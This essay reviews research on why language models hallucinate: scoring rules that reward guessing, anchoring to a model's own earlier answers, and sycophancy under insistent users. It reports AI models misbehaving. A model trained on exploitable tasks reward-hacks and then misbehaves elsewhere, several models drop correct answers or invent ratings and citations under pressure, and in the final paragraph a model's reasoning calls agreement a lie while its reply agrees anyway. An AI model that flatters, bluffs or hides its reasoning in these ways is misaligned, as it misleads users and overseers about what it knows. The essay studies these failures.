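School exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is large, as a student would. Without that information, a model has no way to determine whether the test rewards guessing or holding back.

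Few popular tests penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, and nine give no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, grades replies on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, which would include "I don't know", but a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors.

Penalties can also stop a model from learning when developers use them in training. If the model starts to abstain on every question, all its attempts score zero, and reinforcement learning has no better attempt to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes this kind of collapse.

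### Where false answers come from and why they persist

Kalai and colleagues make a separate claim about how false answers arise in pretraining. They prove that generating true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, in the sense that a pretrained model's error rate is roughly at least twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as true or false. The misclassification rate is high for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

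This result assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the training text, which pretraining encourages. It doesn't involve any reward for guessing, so an invented date from a pretrained model isn't evidence that pressure to answer caused it.

Kalai and colleagues use scoring to explain why false answers survive later training. Developers use test scores to choose data, training methods and models, so they may reject a change that reduces errors if it also reduces accuracy. To illustrate this, the researchers had four models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. With this check, the accuracy of xAI's Grok 4 fell from 49% to 36%, but with a point deducted for each error, its average score rose from 0.02 to 0.21.

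Ranking models by accuracy can also put the worse one first. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the same questions right and 76.8% wrong. Its accuracy was higher than GPT-5-mini's, although GPT-5-mini made just over a quarter as many errors. When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate.

These comparisons show what a developer would choose on accuracy alone, but not how developers actually chose. OpenAI itself writes that evaluations "do not directly cause" hallucinations. The argument applies more directly when developers use right-or-wrong scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, because training then favors guessing over abstaining even if no one consults a leaderboard.

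### Whether the architecture is to blame

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this explanation. They argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the network design behind most language models. They say that a transformer must always produce more text, and that its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is rather than whether the model has the relevant information. If so, rewards could change the style of a model's answers but not the cause of its hallucinations. They propose an external program that checks claims against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if a claim fails.

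A transformer always produces text, but that text can be "I don't know." The evidence suggests that some models can say this at the right times, at least in part. GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have gotten wrong, and the confidence that Kumaran and colleagues measured in GPT-4o separated right answers from wrong ones well. These signals can guide abstention even if Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that they are only statistical. Their objection is stronger when the signal is wrong, because a penalty won't stop a model from giving a false answer it is highly confident in.

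According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. OpenAI's 2025 paper replies that a program could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing arithmetic with a calculator, and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be a poor chatbot, so the example doesn't show how rarely a useful model could hallucinate. The 2026 version of OpenAI's paper still holds that hallucination is not an inherent deficiency of language models, but it doesn't address Ackermann and Emanuilov's critique.

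### What the argument predicts

When wrong answers carry no penalty, a model scores best by answering every question, however unsure it is. The argument therefore predicts that training on such scores lowers the confidence a model needs before it answers, so it should answer more questions and make more errors.

Rewarding guesses does not by itself predict poorer discrimination, which is the ability to tell more reliable answers from less reliable ones across questions. To score well, a model still has to pick its best candidate answer to each question. Having the ability to discriminate neither raises nor lowers its score. The ability might decay if training never uses it, but that is a further hypothesis.

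A scoring rule that rewards guessing doesn't give a model an incentive to flatter or lie. If a user hints at a wrong answer and the model agrees, it loses the point it could have earned with the right one. If the grader looks only at the date, "3 July, but I'm guessing" earns the same as "3 July, I'm certain", so a model can guess at every opportunity and still be honest that it is guessing.

### Scoring stated confidence

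A reward for right answers leaves the model's stated confidence unconstrained. To reward accurate confidence, a developer needs a proper scoring rule, which is one where a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score, originally a measure for weather forecasts, is a common example:

Brier score = (c − o)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If the answer is right with probability p, the average score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on c, and it is smallest when c equals p. A model that is right 20% of the time gets an average score of 0.16 if it states 20% confidence, 0.20 if it states 0%, and 0.65 if it states 90%.

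The Brier score also reflects discrimination, which expected calibration error ignores. Of Cacioli's two hypothetical models, the one that always states 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.09. The one whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones has a better score, 0.074, despite having a worse calibration error and getting fewer questions right.

However, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score, as well as a perfect expected calibration error. Some training methods therefore combine the Brier score with a reward for correct answers.

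Pretraining uses a proper scoring rule, because it penalizes a model more the less probability the model gave to the word that came next. This helps explain why pretrained models are often well calibrated. Reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong scores replaces that rule with one that can distort the probabilities. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. A model that picks them in those proportions is right 52% of the time, while one that always picks A is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability of choosing A towards 100%.

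This is a form of overconfidence that the scoring argument does predict, but it affects the probabilities used to choose a model's words, not its stated confidence. Charts reprinted in OpenAI's 2025 paper fit the prediction, showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The distortion doesn't necessarily harm discrimination. If discrimination is intact, rescaling could correct the distortion, as it did for GPT-4o in Kumaran and colleagues' work.

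### A general habit or an exam policy

A model will guess outside the conditions that rewarded guessing only if it has learned something broader than how to score well on a test, such as a general habit of asserting things. Training questions seldom mention the penalty for an error, so a model may have little basis for recognizing when a guess is unwelcome. Kalai and colleagues describe the resulting models as "always in exam mode". Some researchers have measured falls in abstention after reinforcement learning, which is consistent with this account.

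The habit would be stronger if graders rewarded a confident tone as well as a right answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues, much as DeVilling does, that human raters often prefer confident replies, and adds that reward models inherit this preference. Stating doubt would then lower the reward even for a right answer, so models would learn to overstate their confidence. Raters also tend to prefer replies that agree with them, which would encourage flattery. Both effects depend on raters' preferences, so they don't follow from scoring answers as right or wrong.

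Rewarding guesses might also teach a model to play a character that bluffs. Pretraining text includes many people who pretend to know things, and they often defend what they made up or claim they knew it all along. A model that learned to write more like them might later claim to have recalled a date it had made up.

Some evidence suggests that rewards on a narrow set of tasks can affect a model's behavior elsewhere. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) describes how Qi and colleagues trained a model on 80 tasks where it could cheat to get a high score. The model then misbehaved in situations far removed from those tasks. But they had picked the tasks because they were easy to exploit, and cheating on a task is more obvious misconduct than guessing a birthday.

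The opposing view is that a model learns an exam policy, which means guessing when the context calls for it and abstaining otherwise. People do this too, and are not usually less honest after an exam. The accounts make different predictions about what happens once the pressure is gone:

| What the model has learned | Neutral questions | Stated confidence | Asked where an invented date came from |
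|---|---|---|---|
| An exam policy | Abstains as often as before | Unchanged | No less honest than before |
| A general habit of asserting | Answers more often | Probably higher | May not mention that it guessed |
| A character that bluffs | Answers more often | Higher, even for inventions | Claims to have known it |

GPT-5-mini seems to decide whether to guess based on its instructions, as a student might in an exam. It abstained on most questions by default but on almost none when told to guess. Kalai and colleagues also found that larger models respond to stated penalties. When the models were told in the question that they would lose a point for each error, Grok 4's average score under that rule rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18.

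However, the models did not adjust enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all had average scores below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining every time. The models may have kept answering out of habit despite the instruction, or they may have followed the rule but overestimated their chances of being right. The scores alone can't show which explanation is correct, but a record of the models' confidence in each answer could.

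Naboulsi's own experiments also gave mixed results. He put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 open models, some only pretrained and some trained further. Asking for citations increased invented citations by 47.8 percentage points more in the further-trained models than in the pretrained ones. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect. Much of the invention therefore depended on the prompt, as one would expect from an exam policy.

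But further training was also associated with more invented citations overall (56.7% against 4.8%), which looks more like a general habit. Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be greatest where the temptation to invent was strongest, and it was not. He concludes that the models may have been following instructions, and that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show whether the reward caused the increase. The models were also still being asked for citations when they answered, so his results can't show whether they would keep inventing things after a user stopped asking.

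## Experiments on a model's own earlier answers in a conversation

Within a single conversation, pressure to answer can have a lasting effect only through the text that remains in the conversation, such as a birthday the model made up. Several experiments have tested how a model's earlier words affect its later answers and confidence. None was designed to study forced answers, although the model could not abstain in the most careful one.

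### Showing and hiding the first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models each question twice and varied whether a model could see its first answer when it answered again. Kumaran also led the later work on how GPT-4o decides whether to abstain.

In the main experiment, the model had to pick the latitude of a city from two options, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers recorded its choice and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the letters "a" and "b". They rescaled these probabilities, using a method worked out beforehand, to roughly match the model's accuracy. They then asked the question again in a second prompt that reproduced the first exchange, but with the model's answer replaced by "xx" half of the time.

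The second prompt also included advice from a fictitious model and stated that model's accuracy. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it, or was blanked out. Psychologists can't run this experiment on people because they can't erase a person's memory of an answer before asking again.

Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions under every combination of conditions. It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. These figures average over all three kinds of advice, and most of the changes followed contrary advice, to which the model was oversensitive. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer, but the averages imply that it changed roughly 12% of hidden ones, presumably because its choices are partly random when it is unsure.

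To find out what happened to the model's confidence, the researchers compared it with the confidence of an ideal reasoner:

score = Σ (n/N) × (f − b)

As with expected calibration error, the sum runs over groups of answers, with n answers in a group and N in total. The model's average final confidence in its first answer is f, and b is the confidence an ideal reasoner would have in that answer, given the model's initial confidence and the advice. A positive score means overconfidence. When the advice is blank, an ideal reasoner learns nothing from it, so b equals the model's initial confidence.

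With blank advice, the score was 0.001 when the first answer was hidden and 0.210 when it was visible. Seeing its own answer therefore raised the model's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although it had no new information about the city. Its accuracy can't have risen, because it kept every answer it could see. This "own-answer effect" is similar to what psychologists call choice-supportive bias in people.

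The result most relevant to invented birthdays is that when the model could see its first answer and had no advice, it never changed that answer, even if the answer had been little better than a coin toss. When the first answer was hidden, the model changed its answer more often the less confident it had been.

The effect was not peculiar to one model:

| Model | Fall in changes of mind when the answer was visible (percentage points) | Overconfidence, answer hidden, no advice | Overconfidence, answer visible, no advice |
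|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | −0.079 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | −0.154 | 0.136 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 | not available | not available |

OpenAI doesn't release the probabilities needed to measure o1-preview's confidence. A fifth model, from DeepSeek, did not follow the advice at all, which limited what the researchers could learn from it.

In the hidden condition, GPT-4o lost 15 points of confidence when the prompt told it only that its answer had been replaced and that it could change the answer. Being asked again can evidently suggest that something was wrong. A researcher who compared GPT-4o's initial confidence only with its confidence when the answer was visible would therefore underestimate the effect of showing the answer.

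### Copying, or something more

Language models tend to repeat text that is already in their context. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of a letter, so this tendency alone could have produced their result. They ran three further experiments to test this and other explanations.

In the first experiment, the model had to say which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly. In one condition, the researchers replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed this planted answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time. It was therefore reading the question again, not just copying the earlier answer. Copying may still be part of the explanation, since the model kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of cases. However, some of those cases included advice, so copying may not account for all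 of them.

The second experiment tested whether models favor anything in the conversation over what they learned in training. The researchers invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so both the facts and the model's earlier answer were in the conversation. The effect was about as large as before. The model changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when its earlier answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible.

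The third is the most informative. The prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size, and the effect disappeared. The model switched answers in 31.3% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. If the model had only been repeating a letter, the attribution should have made little difference. The prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which may have led the model to discount that answer. But the prompt in the main experiment gave no accuracy for the model's own first answer either.

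Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model takes its visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence that produced it. This would often be reasonable for a person, who may have forgotten why they chose "b" but can assume that they had a reason. For a model that can look at the question afresh, it counts the same evidence twice. Suppose a model is 55% confident in "b", and treats its earlier "b" as the opinion of an independent witness who is right 75% of the time. By Bayes' rule, its confidence becomes:

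(0.55 × 0.75) / (0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.25) ≈ 0.79

If a near-guess turns into a fairly confident belief, forced answers should be especially harmful, because they have hardly any evidence behind them to begin with. When the transcript includes the user's demand for an answer, a model could use it to recognize the answer as a forced guess and discount it, but this experiment doesn't test whether models do so.

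### Every first answer was compulsory

The first prompt told the model to reply with "a" or "b" in a set format or be scored wrong. The model could not abstain, so every first answer was given under pressure by the definition used here, and there is no comparison with answers the model chose to give. The experiment shows the effect of a visible answer, but it can't show whether pressure makes that effect larger or smaller.

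The pressure continued in the second prompt, which also required an "a" or a "b". Gemma therefore couldn't admit that it had guessed, whereas the chatbot in the birthday example is later free to say that it made the date up. Gemma might have retracted some of its guesses if it had been allowed to say "I don't know".

Choosing between two latitudes is also very different from inventing a date, because one of the options was always right and Gemma picked it about three quarters of the time. The researchers also used harder questions, from a four-option version of the factual question set SimpleQA, on which Gemma was right 40.5% of the time against 25% for blind guessing. The own-answer effect appeared there too, and a statistical model fitted to those results predicted the effect on school mathematics questions well. But all of these questions came with a list of answers to choose from. People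 were less likely to repeat a forced answer if they had made it up themselves, so the effect needs to be tested separately on answers that models make up.

### Essays about Putin

In a second line of experiments, the demand does end during the conversation. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay praising or criticizing Vladimir Putin, then asked for its own opinion of him. They borrowed the design from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are thought to feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. People who agree to argue for something they oppose often end up opposing it less.

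After the essay, the researchers told GPT-4o that the next task was unrelated. They asked it not to base its answers on the essay and to give its true perceptions, drawing on its broad knowledge. It then rated Putin on four seven-point scales, including one for his overall leadership. Control conversations began with an essay on the normal distribution.

In the second of two studies, with 900 conversations, the researchers also varied how they asked. They either demanded an essay on one side or told GPT-4o that it could choose freely, but that one side would be more useful to them. The table gives the average rating in each group, in standard deviations from the overall average.

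| Essay | Demanded | Apparently chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable to Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| On the normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Critical of Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The ratings followed the essay in both cases, despite the instruction to ignore it. The gap between the favorable and critical groups was 1.76 standard deviations when the essay was demanded and 2.32 when it was apparently chosen. The gap without choice was therefore about three quarters as large as the gap with apparent choice.

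Lehr and colleagues were more interested in the remaining quarter. They reasoned that a model that drifts towards whatever is in its context should drift as far after an order as after a choice. To check whether GPT-4o had simply written better essays when it could choose, they had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays on Putin. Adjusting for the ratings did not reduce the effect. They concluded that GPT-4o shows a "functional analog of humanlike selfhood". In the Harvard Gazette article *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), Lehr acknowledged that positive text about Putin would be expected to lead to more of the same, but said that this did not explain the larger effect when GPT-4o could choose.

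The demanded essays matter more for the question of pressure because they come closest in this literature to showing an effect that outlasts a demand. The researchers ordered GPT-4o to write an essay, withdrew the order and asked for its honest view, which leaned towards what it had been told to write. The view leaned less than after a free choice, much as what people are forced to invent lasts less well than what they invent voluntarily. The difference in people may arise because they volunteer only what they already half believe. That explanation is less likely for GPT-4o, since the researchers steered it to one side or the other in both conditions.

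However, an essay for or against a politician is advocacy. GPT-4o knew plenty about Putin, so it was not guessing, and a rating of his leadership has no right answer against which to check its calibration. The request itself may also have caused part of the effect. Asking for praise of Putin suggests what the user wants to hear, even when the user also tells the model to be truthful. To separate the effect of the request from the effect of writing the essay, the researchers would have needed conversations in which they asked for the essay but withdrew the request before GPT-4o wrote anything.

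### Whether it matters who wrote the text

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that a model doesn't need a self to produce these results. They argued that all text in a conversation influences what a model writes next, and that models often respond strongly to small changes in the wording of a prompt. Any effect of the phrase "freely choose" could be an example of this. They repeated the first Putin study three times, but in half of the conversations the user supplied the essay instead of GPT-4o writing it. GPT-4o's ratings moved in the direction of the essay regardless of who had written it. This happened in the ordinary chat interface, in the programming interface, and when they pasted the whole exchange into a single message.

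*Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), by Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, says they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and had stated explicitly that this does not make it sentient. They also say that new data invalidate their critics' evidence. The original disagreement was partly about different results. Cummins and colleagues repeated the study in which every essay was nominally a free choice, and showed that the ratings can move even when the model didn't write the essay. They did not test whether the ratings move less when the model is ordered to write the essay than when it is given a choice, which was the result Lehr and colleagues thought most telling.

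The comparison with people has become less secure. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated a version of the classic experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. The original, from 1983, had 30 participants. Most of the students in the replication wrote in favor of a tuition increase, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. These students became more favorable to the increase than those who wrote about something neutral, but having a choice about writing the essay made no significant difference.

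*From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* reanalyzes the same data by how free the participants said they had felt, and finds that only those who felt free changed their attitudes. This is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups, because the change in attitude may have caused the feeling of freedom. Someone who has come to support a tuition increase may remember writing the essay as their own choice.

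So writing the essay seems to change people's attitudes reliably, but the role of choice is in doubt. GPT-4o may therefore show a clearer effect of choice than people do. One possible reason is that most psychology textbooks describe cognitive dissonance, so GPT-4o's training text probably included many accounts of how people are supposed to react in this experiment. If GPT-4o reproduced the textbook result, its behavior here would tell us little about how it handles answers it has made up.

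The reasons contained in an essay may explain the apparent conflict between the finding by Cummins and colleagues and the experiment in which Gemma ignored an answer attributed to another model. A page of arguments for Putin's economic record can sway a later rating no matter who wrote it. A bare "b" contains no arguments, so any influence it has must come from who chose it, and Gemma seems to have given weight only to its own choices. This explanation is a guess, because the models were different and user-supplied essays might also hint at the user's views.

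It suggests that an invented "3 July" and an invented story about a birthday party could last for different reasons. The date would last only if the model took it for its own considered answer. The story might persuade the model even if the transcript said that a user had written it.

### Longer conversations

An earlier paper, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), described how models can become committed to their first answer. When asked whether a number was prime, ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered "no" immediately and then justified it with factors that did not multiply to the number. When the researchers presented these false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. Having already committed to an answer, the models had often justified it with claims they could have identified as false.

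Models that reason at length before answering are less exposed to this problem, but it can recur in a conversation when they are prompted to answer too soon. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, report that models often solve a task when they get all the information at once but fail when they get the same information a piece at a time. They attribute much of this to what they call self-anchored drift. It can happen without any pressure from the user. If a model offers a provisional answer after the first message, that answer stays in its context and can influence everything it writes afterward.

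*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a direct test of confidence in three more recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered a question, then responded to neutral requests over four more turns, such as to explain their reasoning step by step. Confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points for Claude and changed by less than one point for the other two, although it had been expected to rise as each model elaborated on its own answer.

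Each model answered only 15 of the 150 questions in the multi-turn condition. Confidence did not change on the factual questions, but this gives little reassurance about invented facts, because the models were already 98–100% confident and had little or no room to go higher. Confidence changed only on open-ended questions, where Claude became 9.4 points less confident and GPT-5.2 became 2.6 points more confident.

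*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* emphasizes calibration error more, which for GPT-5.2 rose from 0.355 to 0.629 over the five turns. But GPT-5.2's average confidence rose by only 0.007, so nearly all of the increase must have come from changes in how many of its answers were marked right or wrong. With 15 questions, about four more answers marked wrong would be enough to account for it.

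Gemini's results support the same conclusion. When the researchers repeated the questions independently, its calibration error fell from 0.327 to 0.005 at the second attempt, while its confidence barely changed. Five open-ended answers changing from wrong to right would produce a drop of that size. If the repetitions were independent, Gemini could not have learned from the first attempt, so the more likely explanation is that questions with no single correct answer were marked inconsistently. The study gives reason to doubt that all models grow more confident as they elaborate, but it is too small and noisy to establish much else.

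Other work confirms that a conversation's history affects later answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of confidence. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, one model wrote the early turns and another wrote the last. Compared with using one model throughout, this changed the success rate on an instruction-following test by between −8 and +13 percentage points. Some models did worse after almost any history that was not their own. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß discussed solvable and unsolvable mathematics questions with several models. Some almost completely resisted appropriate correction, while others gave way easily. The tendency to stick with earlier answers therefore varies between models, and a result from Gemma 3 may not hold for a current model.

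### Taking the answer out of the transcript

In all of these experiments, the text that affected the model was still in the conversation when the researchers measured the effect. Only the latitude experiment also included a test without that text. Gemma 3 12B's confidence changed a lot when the first answer was visible, but it returned almost exactly to its starting level when "xx" replaced that answer.

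This result is reassuring about conversations, but it was almost inevitable because the model's weights had not changed. The experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on thousands of forced answers would behave differently in a fresh conversation. It does suggest that the effect within a conversation can be easily remedied by asking the question again in a new one, or by deleting the forced answer before asking how confident the model is.

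The remedy fails if the answer remains somewhere else, such as in an agent's saved notes. This danger partly motivated *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026), in which three open models answered questions with no supporting passage, with a correct one, or with one that GPT-4.1-mini had rewritten to contain plausible errors. Each model answered every question 15 times. The false passages led to consistently wrong answers, including on questions that the models had mostly answered correctly without a passage. On those questions, the models' measured uncertainty stayed low despite the errors.

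Zhou and colleagues used false passages written by another model, so they did not test what happens when a model rereads its own confabulations. Still, a saved note that gives an invented date without saying where it came from may be more like those passages than like Gemma's visible first answer. A model may become more confident in the date if it reads the note as its own earlier answer, for the reasons Kumaran and colleagues give, or may believe the date if it reads the note as a retrieved fact. A label such as "guess, user required a date" might prevent both, but none of these experiments included one.

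## Experiments on users who insist

Some users insist that a model give an answer, even a guess, while others insist that it change the answer it gave. Saying "you must give me a date" makes it harder for the model to abstain, and saying "you're wrong" makes it harder to stand firm, so a model might resist one kind of pressure and give way to the other. Most experiments test pressure to change an answer, although the birthday example involves pressure to give one.

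The two can even have opposite effects on abstention. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), abstention rose by 41 percentage points in gpt-oss and 21 in Qwen3.5 when a user insisted on a claim that neutral evidence did not settle. Part of the rise may have occurred because the user asked the models to confirm the claim, and replies that they could not do so counted as abstentions.

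### Demands for an answer

In a test similar to the birthday example, *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) pressed models to rate a speaker's pain from transcripts that contained no information about it, using three phrasings of each kind of pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek still abstained about 97% and 96% of the time, but Gemini Flash abstained 37% of the time and Llama 8B only 15%. Gemini Flash and Llama 8B were also the only models that confidently made up ratings, and they did so under every phrasing. GPT-5.2's abstention rate fell to 18% under one phrasing, but the other two phrasings of the same demand had no such effect.

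Models forced to answer are sometimes doing more than guessing. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) retested models on questions they had answered with "Unknown", this time without that option. They were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet when asked why they had abstained, they nearly always answered that the question was unanswerable. Their self-knowledge was therefore poor even before they were pressed to answer.

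### Doubt and flat contradiction

In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues found that models often changed their answers and became less accurate overall when a user asked "Are you sure?" Saadat and Nemzer (2026) compared this question with a flat contradiction in *Certainty robustness*. They gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then continued each conversation in three separate ways: the user asked "Are you sure?", said "You are wrong!", or asked for the model's confidence on a scale from 1 to 100. The user never suggested another answer.

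| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 of its 133 right answers when the user expressed doubt, but only 30 when the user contradicted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the reverse, abandoning 9 of its 131 right answers when the user expressed doubt and 93 when the user contradicted it. A test using only one of these phrases would rank the two models in the opposite order from a test using only the other.

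Saadat and Nemzer conclude that good calibration does not prevent models from changing their answers without justification. Their calibration score is a poor basis for this conclusion because it also rewards accuracy. It adds a model's stated confidence when the answer is right and subtracts that confidence when the answer is wrong. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score, 13,795, but could have scored 13,800 by stating 100% confidence every time.

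Judging by their scores, the two models that gave way most were more confident, on average, in their right answers than in their wrong ones. GPT-5.2 scored 8,543, while constant 100% confidence would have earned it only 6,600. To score that high, its average confidence must have been at least 29 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The same calculation gives a gap of at least 24 points for Claude. Both models still abandoned most of their right answers under the challenge that affected them more.

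The study records only whether the second answer was right, so it would presumably count withdrawing an answer without giving another the same as making a new false claim. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) warns that mixing these outcomes can reverse the result of a comparison.

Other experiments also find that wording matters, but they differ on which wording matters most. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers and explicit false claims changed 15–34%. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, used questions with no agreed answer, such as who was at fault in a personal dispute. They compared how often a model took a position when the user nudged it towards that position and when the user nudged it away. Commands expressed with certainty had the most consistent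 effect. Telling models not to be sycophantic made some less sycophantic and others more so. These experiments used single messages, so they show how easily a model shifts but not whether it shifts back.

### Whether models defend the answers they are sure of

When challenged, a model should keep its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested this with seven models and four sets of questions in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*. They sorted each model's answers by confidence, challenged them, and measured how consistently the share it kept rose with confidence. A score of 1 means the share rose with every step up in confidence, and −1 means it fell with every step.

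GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.04 when the researchers measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to its answer being true, but 0.59 when they measured it by how often the model repeated the answer in 100 attempts. Its apparent inconsistency may therefore come partly from how they measured confidence. Better calibration was only loosely associated with a better score, which fits what happened to GPT-5.2 and Claude.

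On SimpleQA, whose short factual questions are the most like a request for a birthday, GPT-4o dropped many right answers when challenged, but it was more likely to drop wrong ones. It kept 57% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. It had been right on 35% of the questions before the challenge, and about 51% of the answers it kept were right, so keeping an answer was some evidence that the answer was true.

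### How a model can be both stubborn and yielding

In the latitude experiment, where seeing its own first answer made Gemma 3 12B more confident, Kumaran and colleagues also measured how far contrary advice lowered its confidence. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule allows. Suppose a model is 80% confident, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should become:

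(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

That is a fall of 17 points. A fall 2.6 times as large takes the model's confidence down to about 36%, so it favors the other answer. When the advice agreed with Gemma, its confidence moved only about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

Gemma even followed worthless advice. With two options, an adviser who is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss, so its disagreement shouldn't affect Gemma's answer. But Gemma switched answers more often than not when its initial confidence was below about 77%.

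Even when Gemma could see its first answer, it overreacted to contrary advice by a factor of about 2.0, after allowing for the boost from seeing the answer. The boost counteracted the overreaction, so contrary advice changed 39% of visible answers, compared with 85% of hidden ones. Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was 9 points too high when the answer was visible and 30 points too low when it was hidden. The model gives too much weight to both its own earlier answers and objections to them, so it can look stubborn when nobody objects and yielding when somebody does.

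The adviser in that experiment was a fictitious model, not an insistent user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) compared how users and other sources influence four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. They took multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but far more often when it came from a seemingly credible source.

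Shapira and colleagues told the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the reply. This made little difference to how often the models agreed, although they should have agreed less if they had only been trying to please the user. The result suggests that much of the yielding comes from giving an unsupported claim too much weight. Flattery could still be the original cause, because a habit of agreeing learned in training might persist even when the user can't see the reply.

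That makes it hard to reduce yielding without increasing stubbornness. When Shapira and colleagues included questions where the suggested answer was right, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. But Opus 5 accepted only 27% of suggestions from trustworthy sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

### Longer arguments

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a second model play a mistaken user who argued for up to 25 turns and adapted each message to the last reply. They counted a collapse when the tested model asserted the user's false belief without qualification. On 100 questions with false assumptions, GPT-5.6 Terra's collapse rate rose from 25% within five turns to 65% within 25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 51% to 97%. These figures include a few questions on which the model could not identify the correct position to begin with.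 Models weakened their position after 44% of emotional appeals and 22% of plain objections.

Tang and colleagues also examined the reasoning that some models write before they reply. The reasoning still contained the correct position in 83% of the factual collapses for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. In its reasoning, DeepSeek described agreement as a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but its reply agreed without the note. This looks more like dishonesty than a change of belief.

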